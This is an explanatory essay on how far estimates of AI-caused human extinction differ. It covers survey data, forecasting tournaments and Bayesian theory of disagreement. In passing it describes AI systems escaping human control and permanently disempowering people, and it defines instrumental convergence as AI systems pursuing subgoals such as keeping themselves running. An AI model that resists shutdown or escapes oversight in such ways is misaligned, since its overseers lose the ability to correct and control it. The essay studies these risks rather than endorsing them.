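# Can evidence settle how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and does AI policy depend on it?

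## What would it mean for the estimates to agree within an order of magnitude?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans by a stated date. People who worry about it mostly fear that AI systems far more capable than humans might escape human control and pursue goals incompatible with human survival, or that humans might use AI to build something lethal enough to kill everyone, such as an engineered pathogen. Estimates from researchers, company heads, forecasters and officials range from far below one in a thousand to near certainty. Some proposed policies, such as halting development of the most capable systems, seem sensible if the highest estimates are right but foolish if the lowest are.

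In public debate, the estimate is usually called "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, defines it as the subjective probability that AI causes an existentially catastrophic outcome, and notes that there is no standard method for calculating it. Both "subjective probability" and "existentially catastrophic" need explaining, since two people can report numbers that differ tenfold just because they are answering different questions.

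### Probability for an event that happens once or never

An insurer can give a driver a 5% chance of an accident this year because about one in twenty similar drivers had an accident in past years. Human extinction has never happened and can happen only once, so there are no past cases to count, and its probability has to express how confident a person is that it will happen. Philosophers call this a subjective probability, or degree of belief. It is a standard tool outside this debate too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that epistemologists and cognitive scientists model a person's opinions as subjective probabilities, and learning as the revision of those probabilities.

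An urn makes the idea concrete. Suppose it holds 100 balls, ten of them red. Someone who puts extinction by 2100 at 10% is exactly as confident that it will happen as that a blind draw will produce a red ball. (Textbooks often use bets for this purpose, but a bet on extinction is no help, because the winner cannot collect.)

A person's degrees of belief have to be consistent with one another. Extinction by 2050 cannot be more probable than extinction by 2100, and the probabilities of extinction and of survival to the same date must add up to one. These rules don't determine a starting estimate, so someone who puts the risk at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 50% can both be consistent.

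Numbers are still useful, mostly because words hide the disagreement. "A small but serious risk" can mean one in ten or one in ten thousand, and anyone weighing the drawbacks of a precaution against the harm it prevents needs to know which. Even some determined critics accept that one can in principle assign a probability to a unique event. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay against governments' use of these estimates, grants this but argues that the particular numbers in circulation have no adequate justification.

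### Odds, evidence and the factor of ten

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. For rare events, the odds and the probability are nearly equal. For example, a probability of 1% gives odds of 1/99.

Odds are useful because they make the effect of evidence simple. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a degree of belief, then takes one line:

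new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a man walks past a friend's house and wonders whether she is in. She is usually out at this hour, so he puts the probability at 20%, or odds of 1/4. Then he notices a light in the window. Her light is on 80% of the time when she is in and 10% of the time when she is out, so the likelihood ratio is 8. His new odds are 8 × 1/4 = 2, a probability of 67%. His companion agrees about how often the light is on but started at 2%, or odds of 1/49, so her new odds are 8/49, a probability of 14%. Seeing the light multiplied both people's odds by 8, which raised his probability by 47 percentage points and the companion's by 12.

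Because evidence multiplies the odds, it makes sense to measure the distance between two estimates as a ratio. Percentage points also make very small risks all look like zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* analyses individual answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest about threats to humanity. Converted to a yearly risk of extinction from AI, the lowest answer above zero was about 1.3 in ten trillion, and the answer at the fifth percentile was about 1.2 in a hundred million. The second is nearly 100,000 times the first, but both would look like zero on a chart in percentage points.

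The estimates also bear on decisions through expected loss, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines in the usual way, as an event's probability times the average loss if it happens. A tenfold change in the probability changes the expected loss tenfold, whatever value someone places on human survival.

Two estimates agree within an order of magnitude if the larger is at most ten times the smaller. Some pairs behave in ways that may surprise a reader used to thinking in percentage points:

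| Two estimates | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% and 1% | 0.99 | 100 | 101 |
| 20% and 40% | 20 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 50% and 99% | 49 | 2 | 99 |
| 10% and 95% | 85 | 9.5 | 171 |

Estimates of 0.01% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point, but the second is a hundred times the first. People at 20% and 40% are twenty points apart, but either would need only modest evidence to move to the other's estimate.

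How close two estimates are depends on whether they are compared by ratio or by difference in percentage points, as one real disagreement shows. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people with low estimates (the "skeptics") and 11 with high ones (the "concerned") spent eight weeks examining each other's reasoning. At the end, the median skeptic gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%. If the concerned group's median had fallen to 10%, the gap in points would have roughly halved, but the ratio would still have been over 80. If the skeptics' median had instead risen to 2%, the gap in points would have shrunk by less than a tenth, but the medians would have been within an order of magnitude, at exactly a factor of ten. The institute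 reported progress in percentage points, a scale on which the concerned had almost all the room to move.

The tenfold standard is weak at the top of the range. It counts people at 10% and 95% as agreeing, though one expects humanity to survive and the other does not. One commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay against the term, complained that a tenfold error either way makes any estimate worthless, since ten times 10% is already certainty. Another replied that the error should apply to the odds, in which case a factor of ten around 10% covers roughly 1% to 50%. The arithmetic is right, but that range is still very wide. The plain ratio of probabilities works well enough for the dispute over AI, because the hardest disagreement is between skeptics, typically under 1%, and the concerned, typically over 10%. Any two people on opposite sides of those lines are more than a factor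 of ten apart, so at least one would have to leave their camp's range for the two to agree by this standard.

### Four outcomes under one name

Extinction, in which every human dies, is the simplest of the outcomes that people call doom. Definitions still vary a little. For example, the 2022 tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction.

In an unrecoverable collapse, some people survive but civilization cannot recover. For the 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute defined this as either a world economy below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or a population below one million, starting before 2100 and lasting continuously for at least a million years. It defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse of this kind. No observer could confirm such a collapse in time for it to matter, but the definition gives forecasters specific thresholds for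 its severity and duration.

Humans might also lose control to AI systems permanently while billions of people live on, some of them comfortably. That would not count as an existential catastrophe under the institute's definition, so long as population and output stayed up. It does count as doom in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which includes permanent disempowerment. Many philosophers would also call it an existential catastrophe, because they use the term for anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points to another ambiguity. One definition in use describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Read literally, this also covers AI systems that keep operating after human extinction.

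The last of the four is mass death short of extinction. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, told 80,000 Hours that the 2022 tournament asked separately about extinction and catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Such a catastrophe would be the worst disaster in recorded history, but humanity could still recover from it.

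Extinction is the narrowest of these. If everyone is dead, humans control nothing and civilisation has collapsed, so a consistent person's estimate for extinction can't exceed their estimate for a broader outcome that includes it. It may be much lower. One reader of the institute's results put extinction at perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. For that reader, switching between the two questions changes the estimate fivefold, so a further twofold disagreement about the world is enough to reach the tenfold limit.

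A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagined a conversation between two people who use the term differently. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose control. Bob gives 5%, meaning that AI will probably not kill everyone, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Bob also thinks loss of control is 95% likely but considers it acceptable, while Alice is not especially worried about extinction. They expect almost the same future but disagree about whether AI control would be acceptable, and neither can tell this from the numbers they exchanged.

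### Deadlines and assumed responses

The choice of time horizon can change an estimate as much as the choice of definition. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years and about 9.5% over a hundred, so two people who agree about the yearly risk can report numbers nearly ten times apart. Few people think the risk from AI is constant, but assuming it is isolates the effect of the time horizon. People who discuss p(doom) use horizons of five years, two centuries and all future time, often without saying which.

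Some estimates are also conditional. A person may mean the chance of extinction if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across most intellectual work. If they put that chance at 20% and the chance of AGI before the deadline at 10%, their unconditional estimate of the risk through AGI is 2%. They could report either 20% or 2% while holding the same opinion.

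The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups gave much closer estimates when it asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The institute changed the time horizon and the outcomes together, so the figures don't show how much each change narrowed the gap. The longer horizon accounts for some of the narrowing, since the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

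The question of what humanity does in the meantime is harder than either of these. A commenter on the essay that argues against using these estimates in policy compared AI with asteroids. An asteroid's path does not depend on people, so astronomers can estimate the risk of an impact if nobody intervenes and then ask how much a deflection mission would reduce it. People do cause climate change, but analysts can still describe a future without new measures against emissions. The commenter could find no such baseline for AI. Without human activity, there is no AI and therefore no risk. Nobody expects a world where people work on making AI more capable but not on making it safe, because companies want their products to do as they are told and so have commercial reasons to work on controllability.

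One can still ask how likely extinction is under one named policy and under another, so the commenter went too far in concluding that the whole probabilistic approach is useless. In the thread behind *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, also asks for estimates conditional on what people do. He suggests that people trade answers to a different question: what is the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction? This question is still ambiguous, but the ambiguity is easier to see, as when a commenter under that post asked whether "prevent" means a risk of 10%, 1% or zero.

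Different assumptions about how governments will respond can alone produce a nearly tenfold gap between estimates. Suppose two analysts both put the risk at 20% without strong safeguards and 1% with them. One is 95% sure that governments will impose the safeguards and reports an overall risk of about 2%. The other thinks there is only a 10% chance that they will and reports about 18%. They agree exactly on what the safeguards would achieve, which is the question a legislator cares about. Something like this happened in the 2023 project. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

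### What "settle" could mean

If everyone names the same outcome, date and assumed policy, evidence could settle the matter in the sense that informed people come to report similar numbers. Such agreement is easy to observe, but it can arise for bad reasons. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes how, once a tournament publishes its median, later forecasters may start from that figure and make small adjustments, so the range narrows though nobody has learned anything. People who share a number also do not always interpret it the same way. The same essay reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which by the essay's estimate is about a thousand times too high for that label.

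On a stricter reading, someone must have shown that the numbers are roughly correct. The outcome itself would do little to show this. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, its survival will have been only 1.1 times as probable on an estimate of 0.01% as on an estimate of 10%, a likelihood ratio too small to change anyone's mind. Any demonstration would have to rely on other evidence, such as tests of the steps that lead to extinction or the forecasters' record on other questions.

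The dispute could also end for practical purposes if the estimates still differed but the gap no longer affected what anyone should do. One of the skeptics in the 2023 project thought this was already true for part of the range, and saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies. The skeptic called both "too damn high". The essay's critics of quantification want governments to choose measures that make sense across many estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader responded by asking whether the measures shouldn't also be good enough if the risk is high. It is far from obvious that any one set of measures would meet both requirements.

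Can research bring the estimates within a factor of ten of one another, with people agreeing for good reasons rather than copying each other? And do governments need that agreement to choose well, or can they do so while informed people's estimates still differ by a factor of a hundred?

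## How far apart are the estimates?

The most careful measurement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (generalists whose short-term forecasts had been unusually accurate) and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and existential risk in general. They made individual forecasts and refined them in teams over four stages. They also explained their reasoning in writing, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.

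Forecasters usually earn their scores by being right, but nobody can check a forecast about 2100 until then. For long-run questions the institute instead used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored better the closer those predictions came. This gives people a reason to think hard, though it directly rewards knowing what others believe.

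Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts:

| AI causes extinction by | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

In 2022, the median superforecaster's and the median AI expert's estimates for 2100 were already within a factor of ten of each other, so reaching that level of agreement required no further research.

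But answers within each group varied widely around the median. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, and at least a quarter of them gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster. Apart from two very low outliers, the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The superforecasters' answers varied even more, with the highest about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. They include the long tail of tiny probabilities that *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converted to yearly risks.

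The factor of 48 among AI experts matters more than the factor of 100 billion. People defend both 0.25% and 12%, and the two might well justify different policies. It's hard to imagine evidence that would distinguish one in a billion from one in a hundred billion, or a government that would act differently on the two.

Some of the difference between the groups' medians comes from expectations about timing. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the median superforecaster's estimate for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the median AI expert's from 2% to 6%, so the ratio fell from 9 to 6. When the institute also moved the deadline to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a ratio of 2.3. These ratios are rough because only about two dozen experts answered and the follow-up asked about human extinction without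 specifying that AI had to cause it.

Discussion narrowed the gap much less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. It also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates would be. This fits the reciprocal scores. Among the fifth of participants who best predicted other people's answers, the median was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, lower and closer together than in the full groups. But that fifth included only five AI experts, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters may predict one another well simply because they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

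The median estimates of the skeptical and concerned groups in the institute's 2023 project ended much further apart, differing by a factor of 167, but the organizers had picked the participants because they disagreed.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked far more people to do far less work each. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how they gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question:

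| Probability of | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances causing extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first version, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

All three versions include disempowerment, so the answers give only an upper limit on what respondents think about extinction alone.

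The second version should get lower answers than the first, because it covers only extinction caused by humans failing to control an AI system, while the first also covers other ways an AI advance could cause extinction, such as helping someone build a weapon. Yet the median for the second version was twice as high. AI Impacts got the same result with different respondents in 2022. Presumably naming a specific mechanism makes the disaster easier to picture.

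A fourth question shows the effect of wording more clearly. AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The "extremely bad" option gave human extinction as its example. This question should produce higher estimates than the direct one, because it assumes that such machines exist and because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment. The median was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, against 16.2% for the direct question. Fewer people seem to give the worst outcome a very high probability when they have to divide 100% among several outcomes.

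Answers varied widely even within a single version of the question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to the first version and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. One reader of Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results, objected that many AI researchers are not very concerned about these risks, may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that most groups responded at similar rates. This reduces the concern about some kinds of bias, but within each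 group, the people who took part might still have been more worried than those who did not.

Non-response could have inflated the mean by a factor of seven at most. If everyone who didn't take part would have answered 0%, the mean over all the people contacted would be about 2.4% instead of 16.2%. The median would be zero in that case, so there is no similar limit on the factor by which non-response could have inflated it.

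AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, about 10% of those invited responded, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. The median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The survey team thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws names from.

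The doubled median exaggerates the change. Respondents seem to favor round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% until about half of them give 10% or more, and then jump to 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version. Averaged over the three versions, the mean rose by about a tenth, from about 16.6% in 2023 to 18.2%.

Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested one explanation for why experts' estimates differ so much, which is that some experts don't know the arguments. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this one. Similarly, Grace and colleagues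 found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. Learning the arguments might make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read them, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations.

### The same number for different events

Ten percent is a popular estimate, but people use it for different events. The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade. The same article describes an assessment for the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance that AI causes more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses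 within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. AI could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone. Someone who gives this event a 10% chance must put extinction within five years far lower, unless they believe that nearly all such disasters would kill everyone.

Other prominent people's estimates are no easier to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk at about 50% with no stated deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving may well be more pessimistic than Williams about the policies governments will actually adopt, but these two estimates aren't enough to tell.

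Lists and medians of such numbers also leave out everyone who declines to give one. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish news summary, reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk between 60% and 80%, others called it low, and a third group thought there was far too little knowledge to make an estimate.

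### How much of the gap comes from the method?

The median AI researcher put the risk at 5% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, a factor of 13. Comparing the researchers' mean, 16.2%, with the superforecasters' median gives a factor of 43, but much of that gap comes from mixing a mean with a median. The researchers' question also covered disempowerment. If extinction made up half of the median researcher's estimate, which is a guess, the factor using medians would be about 7.

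The mean is so much higher than the median because a few very high answers pull it up. If nine people answer 1% and one answers 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. The median better describes typical opinion. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, since a one-in-ten chance that the pessimist is right is itself a serious risk. Either can be reasonable, but it isn't reasonable to compare one group's mean with another group's median.

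Deadlines affect some groups' estimates much more than others'. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question did not change the AI researchers' median and lowered their mean by less than two percentage points. In the tournament, moving the deadline from 2050 to 2100 multiplied the AI experts' median by about 3 and the superforecasters' by about 13. The superforecasters evidently expected most of the danger to come in the second half of the century.

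Estimates can differ by a factor of ten just because different people were asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience of an event at Harvard University nearly the same question that AI researchers had answered in 2023. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were two years apart, but the most obvious difference is that the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction. Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security are also self-selected, because the meeting is for people who work on such risks, and few people who think the danger negligible make it their career. In February 2026, 59 of them gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

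The way a question is asked can also affect the estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million has to write 0.0001%, and many such people probably write 0% or 1% instead. The tournament's organizers tested the effect of question format on college graduates. Grace and colleagues report that answers about AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the organizers asked, and were far lower when the question included the odds of some very unlikely events as examples. Researchers with mathematical training may be less suggestible, but we shouldn't assume they are immune. The zeros in the AI Impacts data are also hard to interpret, because on a ratio scale a zero is infinitely far from every other answer, even if the person who typed it only meant "less than half a percent".

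These effects all help explain why published averages differ, but they explain much less of the disagreement between individuals. The tournament's AI experts answered the same question, with the same deadline and definition of extinction, after months of discussion, and the middle half of their answers still spanned a factor of 48. Rounding and careless reading would mainly affect the smallest answers, which lie outside that middle half.

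### Has the spread narrowed since 2022?

The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 are the easiest to compare because they repeated two questions word for word. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and people spent a year arguing publicly about AI risk. The date by which researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their disagreement about the danger stayed almost the same. On the general question, the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) was 22 percentage points in 2022 and 23 in 2023, and the middle half of the answers covered 19 points both times. On the question about loss of control, the middle half covered 29 points both times. The 2022 samples were small, at about 150 people per question, so the comparison could have missed a modest change.

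These measures could also have missed a change among the lowest estimates, however large the sample, because they are in percentage points. If every skeptic in the survey moved from 0.001% to 0.1%, the mean would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The published figures therefore can't show whether the lowest estimates have begun to rise toward the higher ones.

The newest estimates from a standing panel are for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, not for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is still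 just a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A single expert's estimate can thus change fivefold depending on how fast AI progresses over the next four years.

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a similar catastrophe by 2100, without assuming anything about the speed of progress. The 2026 panel gave a slightly lower number even for the rapid scenario. These results can't show whether experts have become more or less worried as AI has become far more capable, because only 30 AI experts answered in 2022, the 2026 panel has different members, and the newer question counts only catastrophes that AI directly causes.

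One set of answers has clearly drawn closer together, and it came from language models. Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 of them in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, which is within an order of magnitude. Answers from models released since March 2026 varied less than those from older models, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points instead of 5.5. Developers train these models on human writing, which includes reports of the surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to polls, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

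## Should the same evidence bring reasonable people to the same estimate?

In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, the philosophers Nielsen and Stewart argue that rational people who learn the same evidence do not always resolve their disagreements, even if they are ideal reasoners who apply Bayes' rule without error. They call the assumption that such people do resolve them the optimistic thesis about learning. If they are right that this thesis is false, then a hundredfold disagreement that remains after two people have spent months reading each other's arguments does not by itself show that one of them is being unreasonable.

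A skeptic might put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, while a concerned person might put it at 25%. The skeptic's odds are 1/999 and the concerned person's are 1/3, so their odds differ by a factor of 333. Whether more evidence would bring their estimates together depends on why they differ.

### People who differ only in what they have seen

The best-known theorem about disagreement covers people who differ only in their information. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current estimates for an event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. A person's priors are the probabilities they would assign before seeing any of the evidence. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because each person must know both estimates, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows that, and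 so on without end.

Aumann's theorem doesn't require people to share their evidence. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), explain that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. In the earlier example of the man walking past his friend's house, imagine that he and a companion both start at 20% that the friend is in. He sees the light in her window, which multiplies his odds by 8 and takes him to 67%. His companion comes from the other side and sees only an empty driveway, which is four times as likely when the friend is out, so the companion drops to 6%. When they meet and exchange estimates, each knows where the other started and can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the light and the driveway are independent clues, the combined odds are 1/4 × 8 × 1/4 = 1/2, and both people arrive at 33%.

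If the skeptic and the concerned person had the same priors, the skeptic should likewise infer from "25%" that the other person has seen something alarming. Participants in the 2022 tournament exchanged estimates and arguments for months, but mostly did not react this way. Cowen and Hanson write that, in theory, people who have the same priors and know each other's estimates cannot honestly disagree, though they add that Aumann's proof needed strong assumptions.

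The assumption of identical priors seems the most doubtful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call it problematic in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any one member can act alone. They add that it is hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge, and that disagreements often survive a thorough briefing and a joint discussion. Priors matter a great deal for AI because there are no past human extinctions to count. One person may start from how often predictions of technological doom have failed, and another from how badly less capable species have fared alongside humans. If the skeptic already knows that the concerned person starts from a gloomier view, the skeptic learns very little from hearing that person's estimate of 25%.

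Bostrom and colleagues think that people who disagree should ideally reflect on their own fallibility and adjust their views. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this makes sense if disagreement is a sign that someone has made a mistake, but that two people can disagree about shared evidence without either having made one. Splitting the difference would also teach them nothing new about AI, and the result would depend on the method. The average of 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6%, but the geometric mean of the two odds corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%.

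### A gap that shared evidence cannot close

Now suppose the two people have different priors but agree completely about what every observation indicates. Each piece of evidence then has the same likelihood ratio for both, so it multiplies their odds by the same number, and the factor of 333 between their odds never changes. The ratio of their probabilities can change, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

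| Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Skeptic | Concerned person | Ratio of probabilities | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/108 (strong reassurance) | 0.0009% | 0.31% | 332 | 0.3 |
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 3.2% | 322 | 3.2 |
| No evidence | 0.1% | 25% | 250 | 24.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 77% | 78 | 76 |
| 108 (strong alarm) | 9.8% | 97% | 10 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.7% | 2 | 50 |

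The two estimates come within a factor of ten only when the evidence of danger reaches a likelihood ratio of about 108. At that point the skeptic puts the chance of extinction at roughly 10%, and the concerned person is almost certain of it. The gap in percentage points has more than tripled, and they might well disagree more bitterly about policy than before.

Several independent clues can together produce a likelihood ratio of 108, even if each is much weaker. The lit window had a likelihood ratio of 8, so two independent clues of that strength would give 64 and three would give 512. Twelve independent findings, each 1.5 times as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it will not, would also be enough. But findings are not always independent. If researchers run twelve tests with the same method on closely related models, one flaw in the method could affect all twelve results, so multiplying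 their ratios as though they were independent would be a mistake.

Equally strong reassuring evidence lowers the skeptic's estimate to about one in 108,000 and the concerned person's to 0.31%, which raises the ratio between them from 250 to 332. Stronger reassurance would push the ratio closer to 333, so no amount of shared reassurance can bring the two estimates within an order of magnitude of each other.

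The evidence does shrink the gap in percentage points, from about 25 to 0.3, which may be enough to end the practical dispute. If a precaution were worthwhile only above a risk of 1%, the two people would have started on opposite sides of that threshold, but both would now be below it.

Neither person should expect to see the alarming evidence. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* explains that, under the standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's current opinion has to match their own estimate of their future rational opinion. If the skeptic saw a good chance of being at 10% one day, their estimate would already have to be well above 0.1%. The skeptic can therefore assign at most about a 1% chance to ever reaching 9.8%, and the concerned person at most about a 26% chance to ever reaching 97%. So both should think that shared evidence, read identically, will probably leave their estimates more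 than a factor of ten apart. Even a completely successful research program could have this result, if it found that AI is safe.

### Would unlimited evidence be enough?

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who start with different priors and update on the same sequence of events. Their opinions about the rest of the sequence will converge if they agree on what events are possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. For example, two insurers might disagree about how often a new kind of car will crash. After a million cars, both will be predicting next year's crashes from the record, and their original guesses will hardly matter.

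The condition about possible events excludes people who have ruled out something that others have not. Someone who gives extinction a probability of exactly zero has odds of zero, which stay at zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* also states a one-sided version of the theorem. If one person has ruled out everything the other has and more, only the person who has ruled out more is guaranteed to expect agreement. Someone at exactly 0% can therefore be sure that the concerned person will eventually agree with them, while the concerned person has no such guarantee. Some AI researchers in the 2023 survey answered 0%, so this applies to them if they meant it literally.

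Nielsen and Stewart object that rationality doesn't require people to agree in advance about what is possible. When there is a continuous range of possibilities, everyone has to give some of them probability zero, and reasonable people can choose different ones. They prove that, under a somewhat weaker condition, a rational person need only be certain that the two opinions will end in either consensus or polarization.

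The theorem has two more basic limitations when applied to AI. First, it covers evidence that accumulates until it has settled every question at issue, whereas people who must choose AI policies this decade have only a few years of observations. Second, it measures distance as the largest difference between the probabilities two people give to any event. By that measure, 0.0009% and 0.31% are almost the same, though one is 332 times the other. Suppose AI is in fact safe, and the skeptic and the concerned person read endless evidence in the same way. Their opinions would merge in Blackwell and Dubins' sense, but the concerned person's estimate would stay close to 333 times the skeptic's.

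### Evidence that means different things to each side

So far the two people have agreed about what every observation indicates, which is unrealistic. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, studied what happens when people have slight doubts about what observations indicate. One of their examples is a search for a secret nuclear weapons program. Finding radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence of a program, and finding it at three sites seems close to proof. But if inspectors found residue everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments. More of the same evidence can make people less confident in a conclusion, because it can also change how reliable they think the evidence is.

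In the simplest version of their model, two people use a long series of signals to work out which of two states the world is in. Each is almost sure how accurate the signals are, but allows a tiny chance that they carry no information. Suppose one person expects 70% of the signals to point to the true state and the other expects 72%, each within a very narrow margin. If 70% of the signals point to state A, the first person becomes nearly certain of A. The second person can't explain this result if the signals are informative, so they conclude that the signals are worthless and return to their prior. Before seeing any signals, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and that the other person won't. If their priors for A were one third and two thirds, their estimates stay at least a third apart forever.

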